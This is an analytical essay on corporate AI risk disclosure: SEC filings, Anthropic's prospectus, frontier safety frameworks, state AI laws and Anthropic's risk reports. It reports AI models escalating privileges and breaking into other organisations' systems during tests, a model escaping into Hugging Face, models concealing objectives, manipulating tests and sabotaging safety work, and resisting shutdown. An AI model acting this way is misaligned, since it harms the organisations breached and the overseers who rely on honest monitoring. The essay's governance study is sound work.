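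A company whose product might kill people has to disclose this if the deaths could lower the value of its shares, for example through lawsuits, bans or lost customers. It can usually leave out a harm that would fall entirely on outsiders if nobody could make the company pay for it. Item 105, the SEC's rule on risk factors, doesn't require a likelihood, a responsible person or a planned response, so a risk factor lacks most of what a risk register entry contains.

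*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) calls this standard financial materiality and contrasts it with impact materiality, under which companies also report harm to other people even when it costs the company nothing. Supporters of the financial standard argue that harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. This may well be true of a data leak, but as Shavell's model shows, it stops being true once the harm exceeds what the company owns. European sustainability reporting uses both standards, though none of its ten topics is specifically about AI.

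A test based on what matters to investors gives little weight to human extinction, because selling an AI developer's shares to buy Coca-Cola's would not protect an investor from the end of civilisation. Investors should care most about disasters that would ruin the developer but leave the stock market standing, such as one that killed 10,000 people and led governments to shut the developer down. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, says he worries far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures that cost money. He gives the example of CrowdStrike, which lost a good part of its market value after releasing a flawed software update.

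### Thirty thousand annual reports

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) is the first large study of these warnings. It searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. When the researchers checked 385 matches by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI. About a quarter of the companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, so AI is probably a sideline for many of the companies that warn about it.

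To find out what the warnings were about, two researchers labelled 444 sentences from the 2024 filings of 50 companies. They reported the average number of sentences per filing:

| Companies | Legal | Competitive | Societal | Reputational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen at random | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 largest US technology companies | 17 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 that had just begun to mention AI, and only as a risk | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
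| Overall | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Legal risk includes compliance costs, uncertain regulation, lawsuits and intellectual property. Competitive risk is mostly the fear of falling behind or having to spend heavily to keep up. The "societal" label covers harms such as discrimination, misinformation and cyberattacks, but it is applied loosely. It includes a warning from the oil services company Baker Hughes that attackers would use AI in more frequent and larger cyberattacks, which is partly a concern about harm to the company itself.

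The averages look too high. The 50 filings contain 444 sentences, an average of fewer than nine each, so they can't average 11 about legal risk. The researchers may have counted a sentence again for each extra label it received, or left companies with no such sentences out of an average. The overall row also looks like a plain average of the three groups, which would give the ten technology giants as much weight as twenty other companies. The proportions are more useful than the counts, and in every group legal sentences outnumber societal ones by at least two to one.

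That comparison uses the labels the two researchers agreed on most. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80 for legal risk and 0.82 for societal risk, compared with 0.75 for reputational risk and only 0.60 for competitive risk. The study's sample of fifty companies is also small, a keyword search misses warnings that use other words, and the researchers had no systematic way to measure how much of the text was boilerplate.

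None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities. The detailed results also contain no entry for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human values, the category closest to misalignment. The most common category, found for 27 companies, was "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". A warning about hackers is enough to put a company in this category, and the researchers describe the common themes in terms of cyberattacks and fraud, so the count doesn't show how many companies warned about weapons or mass harm.

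The sample included Alphabet, whose AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had already published a frontier safety framework about such capabilities. So at least one company had staff working on a danger that it apparently didn't mention in its annual report.

The big technology companies also tended to attribute societal harms to others, such as customers who misuse a model or suppliers of faulty data, and rarely acknowledged their own part in building the systems. Meta, for example, told investors that it might not have "insight into, or control over" how third parties use its AI.

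### Filings and incidents up to 2026

The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies reporting AI risks rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in filings available by mid-August 2025. A later count put the share at 83%, according to the press release *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (PR Newswire, 2026).

Mentions of AI risk have risen similarly in the annual reports of UK-listed companies, but the order of the most common risks is different. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 of these reports. AI risk appeared in 2.8% of the reports in 2020, 41.2% in 2025 and 66.4% of an incomplete set for 2026. In 2025 the most common categories were competition (27.4% of reports), cybersecurity (25.7%) and operational failure (24.2%). Regulation was fourth, at 20.5%.

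This is weak evidence against the view that corporate AI warnings are mainly about the law. The British study counted reports that mentioned a risk at all, while the American one counted sentences. The model in the British study also agreed only loosely with a person when choosing risk categories (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the order of the categories could easily be wrong.

Jaworski and Sutton counted a warning about AI risk as substantive only if it described a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports met this standard. Their example of a good disclosure is a company spending £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with the EU AI Act, so a company could meet the standard by describing its legal compliance in detail. Seven reports in the whole collection disclosed a harm that AI had caused.

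Allmendinger and colleagues tested more directly whether filings cover harm to outsiders. They collected AI incidents from three public databases and checked whether the company responsible had warned investors about that type of harm, both before the incident and in its next periodic filing. Their filings run to 30 September 2026. For 1,901 incidents they had filings from both before and after:

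| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Neither before nor after | 50.0% |
| Both before and after | 44.5% |
| Only after | 5.2% |
| Only before | 0.4% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm already covered in the filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings did not cover that type of harm before or after the incident.

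The disclosure gap depends heavily on who is harmed. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as elections and the supply of reliable news. Discrimination and privacy harms fell in between. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to accountability, since a person whose data leaks can take action against the company, whereas damage to public debate is spread over everyone and no single victim can do much about it.

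The test was lenient, because a vague sentence about the right type of harm counted as a warning. Even when a mention of any AI harm counted, companies had given no warning of 26% of the incidents. The pattern is easier to check than the reason for it. Executives may find a crashed system easier to imagine than a weakened press, regardless of who can sue.

The study also can't show how well filings cover AI catastrophes, since none has happened. Unlike damage to public debate, a pandemic caused by AI would leave many identifiable victims, and the company responsible would be unable to pay them.

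Once nearly every company gives the same warning, investors can't use it to tell risky companies from safe ones. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies' cybersecurity disclosures were associated with later breaches. The association weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk regardless of their exposure. By contrast, injuries fell at US mines after their operators had to include safety records in financial filings. These records described past events, so they were hard to copy from a competitor's filing.

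### Anthropic's prospectus

The prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, is the strongest evidence that securities filings can address catastrophic risks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes its warning that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic added that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" because of misalignment or self-preserving behaviour. It also said that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. The 50 filings for 2024 did not cover these subjects.

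Parts of the prospectus are specific. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic reported no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. In passages quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also admits that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and warns that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

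The length of Anthropic's risk section got a lot of attention. Axios counted about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, or 28%. The risk factors of SpaceX, a rival in AI, took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15%.

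The length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger, though. Second on the Axios chart, with 50,400 words, was Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, a technology few people consider an extinction risk. Anthropic's 93 pages also cover hiring, computing contracts and local opposition to data centres. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, who noted that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. According to the trade group Bond Dealers of America, the SEC spent years trying to curb long, generic lists. Since the SEC rewrote Item 105 in 2020, companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors, about a sixth of Anthropic's total, have had to add a summary of no more than two pages.

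The best comparison would be OpenAI, which builds similar models but has different lawyers. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, OpenAI had filed a draft confidentially, and as of late October observers expected it to list in 2027, so its risk factors are not yet public.

### Catastrophe as a cost to shareholders

One can read the prospectus as a real change in what a company will put in a legal document. The State of AI, a news site, argued before the filing that Anthropic had given up unusually little by talking about existential risk, because such talk helped it stand out from competitors. But officers and directors sign a prospectus, and investors can sue over what it contains. Anthropic still included the subject, which a company that had only been posing as worried might have dropped.

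Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, reads the filing less favourably. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) acknowledges that it covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents, but objects that it presents each as something that might cost Anthropic money. He has an interest in this argument because he runs a public register of AI harms and wants Anthropic to file a second statement about risks to everyone else. Still, the filing's wording supports him. In one passage that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic lists the consequences of a serious accident caused by another developer's AI as damage to the industry's reputation, public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business".

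His best example is Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The risk here is that a court will hear what Anthropic said about the danger, much like the concern in the DaimlerChrysler memo.

Chakravorti is right about the wording, but it reveals little about Anthropic's motives. Item 105 requires a company to explain how each risk affects the company or its securities, so directors would have to end the paragraph with harm to the business whether or not they feared extinction. Most of the harms he finds missing or barely mentioned are also not catastrophes. He notes that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of professional skills. Anthropic appears to have covered extinction more fully than slow damage to how people work. One would expect the opposite if it had simply left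 out everything too large to pay for.

Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. This is close to the problem Shavell describes, in which a company can't pay for the harm it causes. Shareholders, though, can still lose no more than they paid for their shares.

### Why a warning protects the company that gives it

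If a company's shares collapse, shareholders may sue, claiming it hid the danger. A clear warning in the prospectus is a good defence, and adding another takes almost no effort. NABL's *Disclosing Risk Factors in Municipal Securities Offerings* (2023), a guide by bond lawyers for local governments and other public borrowers, notes that issuers may disclose more than the law requires "to help manage legal risks". Lawyers therefore have good reason to include any risk that someone might later call foreseeable, whether or not anyone at the company worries about it.

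Anthropic had a particularly strong legal reason to include extinction in its prospectus. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. After that public estimate, omitting the subject would have made the prospectus an obvious target for a lawsuit. Legal risk could also explain the disclosure about the four models. Companies can be liable for misleading half-truths, so it would be risky to warn that AI systems might take harmful actions without mentioning models that had already broken into real computers. Legal pressure may have led to useful disclosures even if Anthropic's only motive was to protect itself.

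The protection covers claims by shareholders, but a person injured by one of Anthropic's models could quote the prospectus to show that the company foresaw the harm, just as plaintiffs have used other companies' internal records. The warning therefore added some legal risk, which is evidence that Anthropic was sincere. The evidence is weak, because plaintiffs could already quote years of public statements.

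Some people at Anthropic have been much blunter than its prospectus. The State of AI reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The equivalent sentence in the prospectus begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and gives no probability. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot".

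He also thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the prospectus makes the company look more ordinary than it is, perhaps because investors don't want to hear that it might give up revenue. A filing can understate or overstate how seriously a company takes catastrophe, and readers can't tell which from the risk factors alone. The risk factors list extinction, staff departures and a shortage of computing power as things that could hurt the business, but they don't score these risks or name anyone responsible for acting on them. Anthropic's separate risk reports are a better place to look.

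Passages about strategy show a company's priorities better than its warnings do, because they describe what it intends to do. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that these models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also finds that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic will not slow development on its own and wants any such measures to apply to the whole industry.

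## What AI labs' safety frameworks commit them to

Securities law required Anthropic to describe catastrophe in its prospectus as a danger to the company. In its frontier safety framework, Anthropic is free to write about the deaths themselves and what it will do to prevent them. Eleven other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published frameworks by the end of 2025. These frameworks are the closest thing to a public risk register for catastrophes, though many of the promises in them give the companies a lot of discretion.

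### Separate documents for catastrophes

The big labs handle catastrophic risk in separate documents, with separate staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to the company's usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) supplements Google's wider rules for responsible AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the framework.

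This arrangement avoids one weakness of ordinary enterprise risk management, in which a danger reaches the board only if managers at several levels keep it on the list. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each risk report and send it straight to the board. Catastrophic risks are listed separately from lawsuits, so lawsuits can't push them down the list. The drawback is that nobody has to weigh the two kinds of risk against each other. Anthropic's policy describes no link to a company-wide register, so the directors could approve strict safety rules and then a launch schedule that makes those rules hard to follow.

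| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
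| How bad | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe" harm, with a lower level for "significant" harm |
| What prompts action | A capability threshold, which calls for a stronger argument that the model is safe | "High" capability requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" requires them during development | An alert threshold prompts a closer look, and a "Critical Capability Level" calls for a safety case |
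| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | An internal "governance function" |

Unlike many registers, all three frameworks count harm to outsiders, and their severity scales include harms far worse than the company's own collapse. OpenAI deliberately set its threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people would fall below it. Anthropic gives no general figure, but its threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19.

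The labs' frameworks list different dangers. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The policy's list of threats is a minimum, so Anthropic's risk reports can cover others.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions, including that tests can measure it. In 2025 it moved a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown from the tracked list to a list of research topics, saying that its account of how this could cause harm was not yet mature enough. It planned to move the topic back if a model acquired the ability. Risk officers at Fraser Bank also gave the most attention to what they could measure.

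Anthropic explicitly lists sabotage by misaligned AI as a risk. It is currently most worried about systems that AI companies use heavily themselves, because such a system could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic mostly plans to respond by describing, in its risk reports, its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to be able to argue that its models won't commit such sabotage, but it doesn't guarantee this, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate the tests.

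### Thresholds without a limit on risk

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all tie action to what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is a model that gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Testers can check for that, but such thresholds don't specify how much risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. On that question, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google DeepMind wants an acceptable level that balances safety with innovation, and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument". None of these standards is a probability, so outsiders can't check them the way a nuclear inspector can check a numerical limit.

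In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. The researchers point out that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't see it or notice when it loosens.

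Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between that ceiling and the median differed by subject:

| Subject | Best of all peers combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risk | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risk | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risk | 39% | 17% |

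The low marks for analysis are partly excusable, because nobody has yet worked out how to do much of it for AI. The low marks for governance are harder to excuse, since companies could adopt practices from other industries or from each other. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified.

These scores measure written commitments, which the researchers caution may not match what a company does, so a lab with careful engineers but a thin framework would score badly. The researchers assessed whether commitments were present without judging their quality, and they acknowledge that scoring was partly subjective. The scores are also out of date for the largest labs, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks and OpenAI has published a second one.

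A policy can contain a condition for halting development and still leave the company free to continue. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, records conditions for halting development in 8 of 12 policies and accountability provisions in all 12. But the SaferAI researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big steps like a pause, and often didn't make clear who would make the final decision.

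### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

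Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If AI could automate the work of AI researchers, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even government hackers or the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for that stage include ambitious security research, a central log of all critical AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment. The company also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and grades itself on them, but describes them as public goals, not hard commitments.

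Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then at least match those competitors' safety measures before it continues. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when a pause would be hardest and perhaps most needed. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

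The other two labs also take their rivals into account. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its model adds little risk if other public models are just as capable and have few protections. Each position makes sense for a single company, but if one lab relaxes a safeguard because a second has none, a third can cite both to justify relaxing its own.

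Anthropic's policy places two checks on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create. The policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop in such a case.

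### OpenAI's Critical threshold in use

OpenAI's framework had its most serious test on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. A model is Critical in this area if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

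In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for successful actions, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. It later released Astra, and by November it had introduced an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

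This is rare public evidence that a written threshold for catastrophic harm helped to change a company's plans, and the change was expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) calls this "a fifth of the machine", but the figure covers only the monitored models, not all of OpenAI's computing.

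OpenAI attributes the slowdown both to the threshold and to an incident shortly before, when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Some Astra training continued under the new security rules while many other tasks waited. Whether that satisfied the framework depends on when OpenAI had specified its Critical standard. OpenAI decides what that standard is, and a company that sets its own standard could end a pause quickly by writing one.

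The Hugging Face breach also exposed a gap between the framework and daily practice. Like the engineers at Macondo, OpenAI had listed roughly the right danger in advance. Its 2025 framework warned that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might bypass sandboxing and monitoring, which would compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. But Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

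It is unclear who now does the work the framework describes. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company has promised to revise the framework. It proposed in late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working on a framework to codify this.

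### A threshold that is hard to recognise

AI that speeds up AI research is harder to test for than a cyber threshold, where a model either breaks into a hardened system or doesn't. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An online critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the second criterion would be met too late. Seven months at five times the normal speed would bring 35 months of progress before the rule applied. The first criterion could apply sooner, but only if OpenAI recognised that it had been met. The critique adds that OpenAI hasn't defined a "generational improvement" and that no outside evaluator checked this category for GPT-5.5.

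Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, either observed or expected, so it should trigger earlier. But Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February 2026. The July version clarifies that the threshold has not been crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration.

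A company that can redefine its own threshold when it gets close to crossing it needs a good explanation each time. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes with reasons, whereas the SaferAI researchers found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification.

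### What the laws require

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some now have legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

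*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has advanced similar legislation. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), welcomes the three states' efforts as a move towards a common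 baseline.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. A signatory therefore has less freedom than a Californian developer to decide what goes into its framework.

The rules also differ for models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. California requires a company's framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and New York's requirements are similar. The EU's rules apply to companies that put models on the European market. Its Code calls for them to assess risks throughout a model's life, but it is less clear what a developer must do for a model it never intends to sell.

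The voluntary frameworks differ in how they treat models used inside the company. Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external releases, because it assumes the misuse would come from outside. For misalignment and automated AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated AI research than any model it has already analysed in public.

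### Whether the law pulls frameworks towards compliance

OpenAI offers the best test, because since May 2026 it has had one framework for its own purposes, the Preparedness Framework, and another for the law. The legal one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the Californian law and the EU Code. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

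| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | The four types of weapon of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
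| Rule for the most dangerous models | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Who oversees it | The Safety Advisory Group | The legal department oversees updates |

The legal document is more demanding than the voluntary framework in two ways. It counts much smaller disasters, and it includes loss of control as a full category with three levels of capability, while the voluntary framework leaves most of that subject to research. It covers the same four dangers that the EU Code specifies. OpenAI describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory and has none yet for manipulation, but it has had to put both in writing. Legal exposure here depends on how many outsiders could die, as it did under the Italian workplace law that led Phoedrus to do real safety work, so complying with the law means paying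 attention to catastrophe.

In other ways the legal document is weaker. Its top two levels for cyberattacks and biological threats repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, but it has no equivalent of the instruction to halt development. OpenAI's lawyers also decide which updates the document needs, though safety staff can propose changes and a board committee reviews the important ones. This process gives OpenAI no legal reason to quickly add a newly discovered danger that falls outside the four categories.

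Anthropic's policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. There is a good case for this separation. A law needs a line that a court can apply, so SB 53 counts both $1 billion of damage from a cyberattack and the end of civilisation as catastrophes. If Anthropic adopted that definition, it might spend much of its effort on the smaller event, and it might overlook a gradual loss of control that never produced a single incident large enough to count. Lawyers would also have reason to weaken any sentence that could lead to a fine.

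The drawback is that staff must maintain two systems, and when time is short they will probably prioritize the one backed by fines. Anthropic's most ambitious language is also in its voluntary policy, which has the least legal force because breaking it may not count as breaking the framework that the law requires. California's ban on misleading statements partly closes that gap, because it can apply to claims a company makes anywhere, including in a policy like this one.

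So far the split seems to have protected Anthropic's definition of catastrophe better than its promises. The definition is still broad, but the company gave up its unconditional commitment, citing competition rather than the law.

### How a fine can reward vague promises

Fining a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer promises ten safety tests a year by fixed dates and has a 5% chance of missing each date. On average, it would break its framework once every two years and could be fined up to $1 million each time. A rival that promises only to test its models "as appropriate" could miss all of those dates without a violation, even if it is less careful.

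Half a million dollars a year is trivial to a developer worth $50 billion. But an official finding that it broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and come up in later lawsuits, so its lawyers would have good reason to remove the dates.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of safety evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work, and concluded that its safety policy needed more flexibility. Under a law like California's, the same admission could have led to a fine, so a company might prefer not to disclose a three-day delay.

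Anthropic loosened its deadline before any law imposed such fines, so fines aren't the only cause of vague promises. Precise commitments are also inconvenient when the technology changes every few months. Some of the flexibility is sensible, because a rushed test can be worse than a late one.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting minimum commitments, such as how often a developer must test its models and what results must stop a release. Companies then couldn't avoid fines by promising less. The EU Code partly does this by specifying what a framework must contain. California's SB 53 mostly lets developers write their own rules and penalizes them for breaking those rules, so developers that make the clearest promises may face the greatest legal risk.

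## How the labs' risk reports have held up

A frontier safety framework explains how a company will judge danger, and a risk report gives that judgement. Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025 as practice, and its own policy has required them since February 2026. These reports are the most direct public test of whether a developer can describe the risk of misalignment in a way that others can check.

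### Four threats in February

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the chance that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They rated it "very low, but not completely negligible". They avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that it was below a fixed limit. An internal team and METR reviewed the work, and both accepted the rating but questioned some of the evidence for it.

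Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered all the company's models, including any that only its staff could use. It dealt with four threats and concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model.

| Threat | Safeguards listed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Internal monitoring, security controls, audits for dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
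| Automated research | Monitoring of the model's research abilities, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Filters that block dangerous conversations, vetting of exempt users, protection against theft of the model | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Monitoring of the model's abilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

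For automated research and new weapons, Anthropic relied mostly on the model not being capable enough to do much damage. The company can use monitoring to detect when that stops being true, but monitoring doesn't make a capable model safer.

Sabotage here means a model using its access to an organisation's systems to make a future catastrophe more likely, for example by distorting safety research or planting flaws in code. Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. This criterion can be used to score causes of catastrophe that might do no direct damage themselves. Ordinary risk registers score such causes badly.

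Anthropic had made the detailed argument about Opus 4.6 in a separate sabotage report earlier that month. It rests on four claims:

1. Anthropic's normal training is unlikely to give a model consistent dangerous goals.
2. Tests and monitoring found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. It isn't good enough at secret reasoning or long, complicated plans to do great harm while people are watching.

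The second claim depends on the third, because a clean test result means little if the model can hide what the test is meant to detect.

### METR's doubts about the evidence

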